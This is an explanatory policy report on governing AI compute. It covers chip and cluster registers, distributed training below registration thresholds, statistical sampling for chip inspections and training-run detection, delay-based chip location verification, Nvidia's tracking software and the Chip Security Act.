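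A list of covered chip models also needs constant updating. Epoch AI originally tracked five designers and has since added the Chinese company Cambricon. It still leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. This omission is reasonable for estimating world totals, but in a legal register it would exempt companies that design their own chips.

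### The case for trying to count them all

Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Their draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and consolidate its chips in monitored facilities.

Consolidation is the strongest part of the argument, because it reduces what inspectors have to prove. Without it, an inspector who finds 500 chips in a warehouse has to establish what the chips were used for, and the owner may have erased the evidence. Under the draft, the inspector only has to show that there are more than 16 chips and that nobody was monitoring them. Consolidation also leaves fewer places to watch.

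The rule also applies to chips that nobody has declared, so Scher and colleagues would supplement declarations by having intelligence and law-enforcement agencies search for missing chips, partly through short-notice inspections. They argue that the search is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier developers need thousands of them.

They also acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, that the restrictions would be costly for industry, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A complete list of chips and their locations would itself be sensitive information that others would have reason to steal.

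Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A register of every other AI chip in the world would cover about 97 percent of total capacity. That would be excellent for most statistical purposes, but whether it is enough for a treaty depends on how many chips a violator needs and whether those chips have to be in one place.

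### Where one cluster ends

An overseer would need far fewer entries to register clusters instead of individual chips, but public lists of clusters are even less complete than estimates of chip sales. Epoch's data on large AI data centers cover only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited. Chip sales show up in company revenues, but owners have no general duty to publish how they connect their machines.

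A register of clusters needs a minimum cluster size. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's data, no single site reached that size until September 2024. By June 2025, the largest site had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the record size has been doubling every seven months. A fixed threshold can therefore go from covering almost no owners to covering many within a few years.

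Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times lower than the executive order's. It would cover many university laboratories and small companies as well as large ones. Dividing the world's 2025 stock into groups of that size would give 1.25 million groups. The real number would be much smaller because most chips are in large data centers, but the register would still have far more entries than one based on the executive order.

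The overseer also has to decide which chips count as one cluster. Counting by building is easy to check, but developers can link buildings. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch, Sevilla and Troynikov described a hypothetical network of 23 large data centers, joined by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, that could train one model. Counting by building instead of by network would turn this one cluster into 23.

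Counting clusters by network requires a minimum connection speed, such as the 300 gigabits per second in the rule that BIS proposed in 2024 to implement the executive order. An owner can avoid that rule by using slower connections, if the training method tolerates them. Counting by owner needs no minimum speed, but it would count all of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as one cluster and would miss several companies that had secretly agreed to train a model together.

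The definition of a cluster matters less if the register lists individual chips. If it records each chip's holder and location, the overseer can add up the chips by building, company or city, and can do so again if the definition changes. A register of clusters leaves out every group of chips below the threshold, so the overseer can't use it to count those chips under a new definition.

### Training on many small sites

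Groups below the threshold matter if they can be used to train large models. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more, which favors putting them all in one place. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue from the result.

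In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how far an evader could get this way. He built a simulator based on published experiments. In his main scenarios, the evader has about two years and uses sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, connected at 100 megabits per second, a household internet speed.

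The simulator counts the operations that all the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the evader needs twice as many operations as a developer with one large data center. Letting the copies drift apart between exchanges lowers efficiency by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the summaries lowers it by about 1 percent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, which lowers efficiency by 10 to 85 percent.

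The table shows the cheapest arrangements Rahman found. The last two columns convert the number of sites into H100-equivalents and compare that total with the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025.

| Useful compute (FLOP) | Number of sites | Hardware cost | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | $1.6 million | 32 | 0.0002% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | $31 million | 540 | 0.003% |
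| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 625 | $441 million | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 75,000 | 0.4% |

The first row reaches the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training altogether. The second reaches the level at which the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations. The third matches the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, and the last reaches the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. None of the sites would be big enough to require registration as a cluster under any threshold that Rahman examined.

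The resulting models would be worse than you would expect from these numbers. A small site has little memory, so the evader has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in one data center, although the smallest run loses almost nothing.

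The larger figures also rely on considerable extrapolation. The biggest published training run of this type used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the amount in the table's first row. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times that number. He considers it well established that distributed training can exceed the legal thresholds, but the exact costs at the top of the range are much less certain.

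One remedy is to add a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can hold a larger model while remaining under 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman proposes also requiring a site to register if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In his simulations, this forces the evader to run about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality and raises the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run by about half.

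Rahman expects more from a register of individual chips, especially if the overseer can check their locations remotely. Splitting up a cluster hides it from a register of clusters, but at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP the split cluster is only 37 percent efficient, so the evader needs almost three times as much hardware as an ordinary developer. If most of the world's chips are on the register, someone who buys 16 at a time for dozens of addresses leaves a pattern in the sales records, as a money launderer does with many small bank deposits. Rahman rates a register with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private evaders and moderately effective against states.

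The argument is persuasive for the largest runs, but it fails at the bottom of the table because no realistic register could guarantee detection of 32 missing chips. Even with every chip registered, two owners could lawfully hold 16 each and train a prohibited model together. To prevent that, an overseer would have to monitor what small groups of chips are doing as well as where they are.

To make a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run impossible with unregistered chips alone, the register would have to miss fewer than 75,000 H100-equivalents, which means covering more than 99.6 percent of the 2025 stock. Missing only the smuggled chips would still leave too many unregistered, since Epoch's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine times the number needed for such a run.

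But those chips belong to different owners. An evader would have to buy them from many smugglers and resellers, then find people to install and maintain them at thousands of addresses. Any of these people could report the operation, and Rahman recommends paying them to do so.

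## How many chips must inspectors check if they take a sample?

If the world's 20 million AI chips are on a register, a random sample of a few thousand is enough to reveal large-scale smuggling, but inspectors would have to check nearly all of them to be fairly sure of finding a single missing chip. The sample size therefore depends mostly on how many missing chips the verifier can safely overlook.

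### The basic formula

Suppose that a register lists S chips and that N of them are no longer where it says they are. An inspector picks one chip at random and goes to look for it. The chance that it is missing is N/S, so the chance that it is there is 1 − N/S. If the inspector picks n chips, the chance that all of them are there is (1 − N/S)<sup>n</sup>. The detection probability p is the chance that at least one is missing:

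p = 1 − (1 − N/S)<sup>n</sup>

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen detection probability:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald apply this formula to AI chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In their example, 10,000 of 1 million export-controlled chips are missing. For a 90 percent chance of detecting this, BIS, the US export control agency, would have to inspect about 230 chips, which is ln(0.1) divided by ln(0.99), or −2.303 / −0.01005.

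With a stock of 20 million, the same 10,000 missing chips are 1 in 2,000, and inspectors need about 4,600 checks. If 100,000 chips are missing, they need about 460. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need 2.3 × S/N checks for a 90 percent chance of detection, where S is the stock and N is the number of missing chips. The multiplier is 3 for 95 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent.

The formula is slightly wrong because it allows the inspector to draw the same chip twice. This hardly matters when the sample is small. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), whose inspectors look for pests in shipments of fruit and timber, accepts the shortcut for samples of less than 5 percent in IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008). For larger samples, the exact formula is the one that Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted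 Single Party*, use for audits of datasets:

p = 1 − C(S − N, n) / C(S, n)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. If only one chip is missing, the formula reduces to p = n/S, so a 90 percent chance of finding it requires checking 90 percent of the stock. For the same chance, the simpler formula would require 46 million checks in a stock of 20 million chips. The table gives rounded results from the exact formula.

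| Missing chips | Checks needed in a stock of 1 million | Checks needed in a stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 455,000 |
| 10 | 206,000 | 4.1 million |
| 1 | 900,000 | 18 million |

If 10,000 or more of the 20 million chips were missing, inspectors who made 4,600 checks would probably discover at least one missing chip. If they find every chip they check in place, they still can't conclude that none of the 20 million is missing.

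### How many missing chips matter?

Nuclear inspectors choose their sample sizes in much the same way. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA calculates the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. In effect, the amount needed for a bomb sets N. No government or agency has agreed on an equivalent amount for AI chips.

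Fist and Grunewald chose 10,000 because it is roughly the size of a large training cluster. In the cheapest version of their proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers every two weeks, and the owners would mail those chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would read each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and check the package's receipts to see where it came from. They would return the chip after a day or two.

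BIS would need to check about 460 of every 1 million chips a year, or roughly 1 in 2,000, to have a 90 percent chance of detection within any six-month period. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications replaces about nine times that share of its chips every year because of faults, so the inspections would add little disruption. As long as N stays at 10,000, the share stays the same as the stock grows, so 20 million chips would require about 9,200 checks a year.

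Most of the cost of inspections is fixed. Fist and Grunewald budget $9.9 million a year for 33 staff and about $0.9 million for scanners and replacement chips, plus $200 for each inspection. With 500 inspections a year, the total is $10.9 million, or about $22,000 per chip. With 9,200, it would be about $12.7 million, or $1,400 per chip. The offices could handle up to 30,000 inspections a year, for about $17 million. Three months before the working paper appeared, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) estimated in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that a program of 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million.

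The same working paper says elsewhere that smugglers should ideally get no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year into China, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of 10,000. For a 90 percent chance of noticing the loss of 100 chips within six months, BIS would need 46,000 checks a year even with the 2023 stock of 1 million chips, and more than 900,000 with a stock of 20 million. The proposed program could reveal smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer, but it would usually miss smuggling of tens or hundreds of chips a year.

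Regular sampling eventually catches smaller violations if the chips stay missing. In a stock of 20 million, a round of 4,600 checks has only a 21 percent chance of finding any of 1,000 missing chips. With two such rounds a year, the chance rises to 60 percent after two years and 90 percent after five. By then, the smuggler may have finished the work they wanted the chips for.

Smuggling has been large enough for a small sample to detect. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would reach China that year. Their later estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips for the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. If these were all H100s on a register of 20 million chips, about 70 random checks would have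 had a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But BIS had no register to draw from. It did not know where exported chips were or who was supposed to own them, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*.

The IAPS report also warns that exporters and resellers might leave sales unreported or supply false information. It argues that random inspections would give them a reason to keep the register accurate, since a wrong entry could lead to a failed check.

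### Catching a prohibited training run

A chip can be exactly where the register says it is and still have taken part in a prohibited training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapts the sampling formula to this problem. Under this proposal, AI chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors would look for a snapshot from a prohibited run. The number of chips they have to inspect in each monitoring period is

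s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × (T<sub>m</sub> / T)

The variables are:

- s: the number of chips inspected per monitoring period
- p: the detection probability
- H: the size of the smallest run that the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP
- a: the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T: the length of the training run in days
- C: the number of chips the holder has
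- f: the average number of snapshots a chip records per day
- T<sub>m</sub>: the length of a monitoring period in days.

The equation has the same structure as the basic formula. C is the stock. H / aT, the number of chips needed to finish the run in T days, replaces the number of missing chips. The term 1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup> is the chance that a chip used in the run recorded at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. If a chip records a snapshot every ten days on average and the period lasts 30 days, that chance is 95 percent. T<sub>m</sub> / T reduces the sample when a run lasts for several monitoring periods, because the inspectors have several opportunities to catch it.

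Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at full speed performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day, so 386 of them could reach that limit in 30 days. In a stock of 20 million H100s, about 1 in 54,500 would have taken part and recorded a snapshot. The verifier would need about 126,000 inspections every 30 days, or 1.5 million a year, for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of these chips.

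Even this does not guarantee detection at the limit. A snapshot from the first 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP does not prove that a run exceeded the limit, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's equation therefore applies to runs that continue to at least 2H. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the verifier would have to set H at half that amount, which would double inspections to about 3 million a year.

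Shavit's figures for H100 chips and 30-day training runs show how quickly the sample grows as the run gets smaller. GPT-3 and PaLM are language models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two rows are hypothetical models.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, holder with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
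| PaLM | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

The stock figures are now out of date. In 2023, Shavit used 10 million chips to represent the world's stock several years later, since that was more than five times the number in existence in 2022. By the end of 2025, the actual stock was about twice Shavit's figure. Shavit also calculated that if chips became three times as fast as an H100, a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need a third as many chips, and the verifier would have to make 232,000 inspections a year in a stock of 10 million. If an inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, reading their records and looking for tampering, this would take 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. On the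 same assumption, 1.5 million inspections would take 1,500 people.

Evaders gain little by changing the length of a run. If they use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each round of sampling is less likely to include one of those chips, but there are ten times as many rounds. Shavit finds that stretching a run to even 100 times its length reduces the detection probability by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips are likely to have one.

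Cooperation between holders is a more serious problem. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the chips for a training run, a verifier who audits one of them is looking for a tenth as many chips as expected. Shavit proposes sampling from all holders as if they were one. A verifier who had been checking one company with 100,000 chips for a run the size of PaLM would then have to make 100 times as many inspections (the fourth column of the table instead of the third). Shavit considers this kind of global monitoring feasible only for the largest runs.

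### When one visit covers a whole site

The calculations so far count every chip as a separate check, but an inspector who travels to a data center would normally look at more than one chip. Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of AI chips be required to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. On a typical visit, an auditor would count the servers and choose a few at random for closer inspection.

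They estimate that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The visits would cost about $3,000 each, or about $2.5 million a year per million chips, which is 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. They treat this cost as an upper bound because competing auditors would have an incentive to develop cheaper methods.

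At that rate, auditors would make 420 visits in six months. If each visit covered one chip, the chance of finding a particular missing chip among a million would be 0.04 percent. The estimate is much higher because counting the servers at a site checks all of its chips at once. Suppose the million chips are in 200 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Visiting 190 of them would cover 95 percent of the chips, which would take 950,000 checks if inspectors checked one chip at a time.

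Favoring larger sites also reduces the number of visits. Suppose instead that ten data centers have 90,000 chips each and 1,000 small sites have 100 each. If auditors visit all ten data centers and half of the small sites, they cover 95 percent of the chips in 510 visits. If they chose sites without regard to size, they would need about 960 visits to cover the same share on average.

But a smuggler chooses which chips to divert. In this example, someone who takes a chip from a small site has a 50 percent chance of avoiding a visit, although the average detection probability is 95 percent. If the smuggler knows the inspection schedule, the verifier should judge that schedule by the detection probability at the least-visited site.

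The estimate also depends on what auditors notice on site. A data center with 5,000 chips might have 625 servers with eight chips each. If the operator has sold 25 of the servers and replaced them with convincing dummies, a count of the servers will still be correct. Auditors who open ten servers at random have a 34 percent chance of finding a dummy. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to open about 70.

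The table compares the three proposals. The first two figures are for missing chips and the third is for a training run.

| Proposal | What one check covers | Checks a year per million chips | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | One chip | 460 | 90% within six months if 10,000 chips are missing |
| Aarne and Grunewald | One site | 840 | 95% within six months for one random chip |
| Shavit | One chip and its records | 7,700 | 90% within 30 days for a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

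The audits would cost about $50 million a year for a population of 20 million chips, four times as much as inspecting chips by mail. But the verifier would have a good chance of noticing the loss of a single server at most sites, which the mail-in program would almost never detect.

### Testing the assumptions

A smuggler can lower the chance of detection without changing the number of missing chips. The examples below all start with 10,000 of 20 million chips missing, where 4,600 random checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

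Some checks fail because the inspector accepts a replica or misreads a record. The IPPC standard accounts for this by multiplying N/S by the chance that an inspector recognizes a bad item on examining it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses a similar term for the chance that inspecting a satellite detects a nuclear warhead on board. If inspectors recognize 80 percent of the replicas they examine, they need about 5,800 checks instead of 4,600. At 50 percent they need 9,200, at 10 percent they need 46,000, and if they can't recognize any replicas, even a full census won't find them.

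Inspectors will also find chips that are missing for innocent reasons. On average, a sample with a 90 percent detection probability contains only 2.3 diverted chips, however large the stock is. If 0.5 percent of the entries in the register are out of date because of repairs or clerical mistakes, the same sample will contain 23 of those entries. Inspectors then have to follow up about 25 discrepancies to find the two or three that matter. If they dismiss small numbers of missing chips as normal, they will not detect the diversion.

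If inspectors draw individual chips from the whole register, it makes no difference whether the missing chips are concentrated at a few sites. But inspectors who travel will want to check many chips at each stop. Suppose the 20 million chips are in 2,000 data centers with 10,000 each. The inspectors choose 46 data centers and check 100 chips in each, which again makes 4,600 checks. If every data center is missing five chips, they still have a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If one data center is missing all its chips, they will find out only if they choose that data center, which has a 2.3 percent chance of happening. The IPPC standard says that clustering has only a small effect in most plant inspections, but someone hiding chips, unlike pests, could choose where to concentrate the losses in response to the inspection plan.

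Advance warning is most dangerous when it tells the holder which chips the inspectors want, because a smuggler then has to recover only the two or three smuggled chips in the sample, not all 10,000. If there is an 80 percent chance of getting each one back in time, the verifier needs about 23,000 checks to restore the 90 percent detection probability. The mail-in proposal depends on deadlines too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China undetected. In an unannounced visit, the inspector can reveal the serial numbers on arrival. BIS staff, however, notify foreign governments or companies of checks in advance, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

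Holders may also borrow chips from other sites to fill gaps, as with nuclear material. Suppose that a company declares ten halls with 1,000 chips each but has secretly sold 1,000 of the 10,000. If inspectors only count chips, the company could move chips between halls to keep any nine full, so inspectors would have to visit all ten at the same time to see the shortage. Checking serial numbers takes less work. If inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips, 22 checks give them a 90 percent chance of picking at least one chip that the company no longer has, as long as it can't forge the numbers.

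When a holder does not respond, the result depends on how the verifier treats the incomplete check. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS officers made 676 checks abroad related to the export controls on Russia and Belarus. They rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable, but could not complete the other 94, or 14 percent, for reasons such as lack of cooperation or failure to locate the company. If a random 14 percent of the 4,600 chip checks could not be completed, the detection probability would fall only from 90 to 86 percent. But if the holders who had diverted chips were the ones who did not respond, the completed checks would find no missing chips.

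The verifier can prevent this by treating a missing response as a failed check. Fist and Grunewald suggest that if an owner does not send in a chip on time, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, visit the owner's premises or temporarily bar it from buying more. Honest owners would then need a way to explain delays, because otherwise a lost parcel could stop them from buying chips.

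A check can also fail because the verifier never carries it out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong and found that 23 had never taken place. The bureau's managers did not know this until the audit.

Finally, the sample must be drawn at random. A company that can choose its own sample will leave out the missing chips, and a government may suspect foreign inspectors of choosing the sites they want to spy on. Karamuk and colleagues propose a solution for private datasets that could also work for a register. The holder first submits a digital fingerprint of every item to several independent servers, so the list can't be changed afterwards. A few seconds later, a public network generates a random number that neither side can predict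 or control, and this number determines the sample.

The holder must not be able to repeat the draw. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100, the holder has a 35 percent chance of escaping detection. If the holder can secretly make five draws and submit the best one, that chance rises to 88 percent.

### When to check some holders more often

BIS tries to check the shipments with the highest risk rather than a random sample. In fiscal year 2024, it made 174 post-shipment checks on nearly 1.8 million exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong, or about 1 in 10,000. A random sample of that size would have had a 90 percent chance of finding a violation only if there were about 23,000 or more violations among the exports. Selecting high-risk shipments improves this chance if BIS's judgments are good. But as the IPPC standard points out, inspectors who look only where they expect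 problems can't draw a statistical conclusion about everything else.

Inspectors can make far fewer checks if they sample only the group of owners that the missing chips came from. Suppose that the five biggest owners have 14 million of the world's 20 million chips and other holders have the remaining 6 million. If all 10,000 missing chips came from those other holders, inspectors who checked only that group would need about 1,400 checks instead of 4,600. But they would have no chance of detecting the loss if the chips came from one of the big five.

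Adding 500 checks of the big five would give a 30 percent chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000 chips there. To raise that to 90 percent, inspectors would need about 3,200 checks of the big five as well as the 1,400 elsewhere. The total, 4,600, is the same as in a simple random sample. Heavier sampling of risky holders therefore saves work only if the verifier accepts a lower detection probability for the others.

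That can be reasonable if other factors make the trusted holders unlikely to divert chips. A large cloud company has more to lose from a violation than a newly founded reseller, and more employees who might report one. Fist and Grunewald recommend fewer inspections for trusted companies and more for buyers with a higher risk of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits mainly for high-risk exports because of the labor involved.

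The verifier can keep some of the advantages of random sampling by giving every chip a known chance of selection, with a higher chance for chips that have riskier holders. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes models for security checks in which an item's chance of inspection depends on its risk profile. One approach it discusses is to set these chances to minimize the probability that a terrorist gets through. For chips, this would mean checking trusted companies often enough that they did not become the easiest source for smugglers.

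Risk-based sampling also requires a consistent way to judge risk. In its audit of the Russia and Belarus controls, the inspector general's office found that BIS specialists used different methods to select shipments. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out risk assessments or recorded the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could check afterwards whether they had chosen the right shipments.

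Exempting a group from checks is riskier than checking it less often. Fist and Grunewald suggest that BIS could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. This would spare many universities and small companies the trouble of mailing in chips. But two exempt purchases of eight chips each would equip one of the 16-chip sites in Rahman's simulations of distributed training.

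## Can chips report their own identity and location?

Nobody could inspect 20 million AI chips in person, but many can respond to queries over the internet. A server sending 230 queries a second would reach all 20 million in about a day. If the verifier can trust the responses, it can come close to a full count of the register without visiting every site.

Satellite positioning is unreliable for locating AI chips. Data-center walls and equipment interfere with GPS signals, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Internet addresses and nearby cell towers are also easy to fake. Most proposals therefore use delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

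### How the timing works

The verifier first sets up a landmark, a trusted server at a known address. A check then has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its own hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.
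4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. The signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place, as long as nobody has stolen the key. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity this way, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

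Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal had at most half a millisecond to reach the chip, so the chip is within 150 km of the landmark. The clock also runs while the chip computes its signature, and each millisecond of computing adds another 150 km to the maximum possible distance.

The owner can make a chip reply late but not early. Suppose a chip is 20 km from a landmark in Singapore and its owner adds enough delay to stretch the round trip to 10 milliseconds. The verifier can then conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. A smuggler who wanted a chip in Shenzhen, in southern China, to appear to be in Singapore would need to shorten the round trip instead. But Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, while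 a reply after 30 milliseconds could come from either city.

With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. IAPS cites recent methods with a median error of less than 10 km when there are many well-placed landmarks, but errors can reach about 1,000 km. The more precise methods use typical delays to estimate the chip's distance from each landmark, instead of only setting an upper limit on it. An owner can distort these estimates by adding delay, which makes the chip seem farther from a landmark than it is.

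### Why honest chips can fail

Internet signals travel through glass fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, which is slower than light in a vacuum, and they rarely take the shortest route. IAPS traced data that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. Light in fiber takes 55 milliseconds to travel that route. Using the vacuum speed of light to convert that delay into a distance would only show that the sender was within about 16,600 km of the landmark.

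For the same reason, a chip close to a landmark may reply too slowly to prove that it is close. After experimenting with real network delays, IAPS concluded that this could happen to more than half of chips whose locations were reported truthfully, under the strict light-speed test. The verifier can draw smaller circles by assuming a slower signal, but a cheat with a faster connection than assumed may then make a chip seem closer than it is. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical speed for ordinary internet traffic.

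| Assumed signal speed | Greatest distance for a 1-millisecond round trip | Greatest distance for 10 milliseconds | How a cheat could beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond | 150 km | 1,500 km | Not possible |
| Light in fiber, 200 km per millisecond | 100 km | 1,000 km | Radio or satellite link |
| Ordinary internet traffic, 100 km per millisecond | 50 km | 500 km | Direct private fiber line |

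To enforce export controls, BIS mainly needs to know that a chip is not in China, which doesn't require an exact address. For a chip in Singapore, a fairly slow reply is enough to rule out China. Ruling out a country is harder near its borders. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip answered within two-thirds of a millisecond.

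### What remote checks cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares five ways of locating chips: on-site, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and remote location methods. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that only on-site inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Mail-in inspections, the cheapest form of sampling that Fist and Grunewald proposed, were not secure enough.

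The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as on-site inspections. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads, because remote checks have serious limitations.

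Remote checks are cheap because one landmark server can query many chips. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most 63 cents per chip in a stock of 20 million. On-site audits of the same stock would cost about $50 million a year. IAPS's own paper gives a much lower figure, under $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. The number of landmarks may explain the difference. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the verifier might not have to build many of its own.

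### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could already do part of this work. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, on November 30, 2026, the company said the software covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that Nvidia would require some overseas cloud providers specializing in AI to use it. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for use in Commerce Department audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays and data from the servers.

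A hundred thousand chips are about half a percent of the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. They are also unlikely to be typical, because Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 to help customers monitor their own chips, and a smuggler had no reason to install it. The new requirement will reach more reluctant customers, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

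### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that would also make chip companies report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

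The March text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. This leaves out chips that stay in the United States. The mechanism does not have to be a remote check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
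- periodic certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves.

The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the law without creating anything like a full count. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits only have to be "periodic", so they need not be unannounced.

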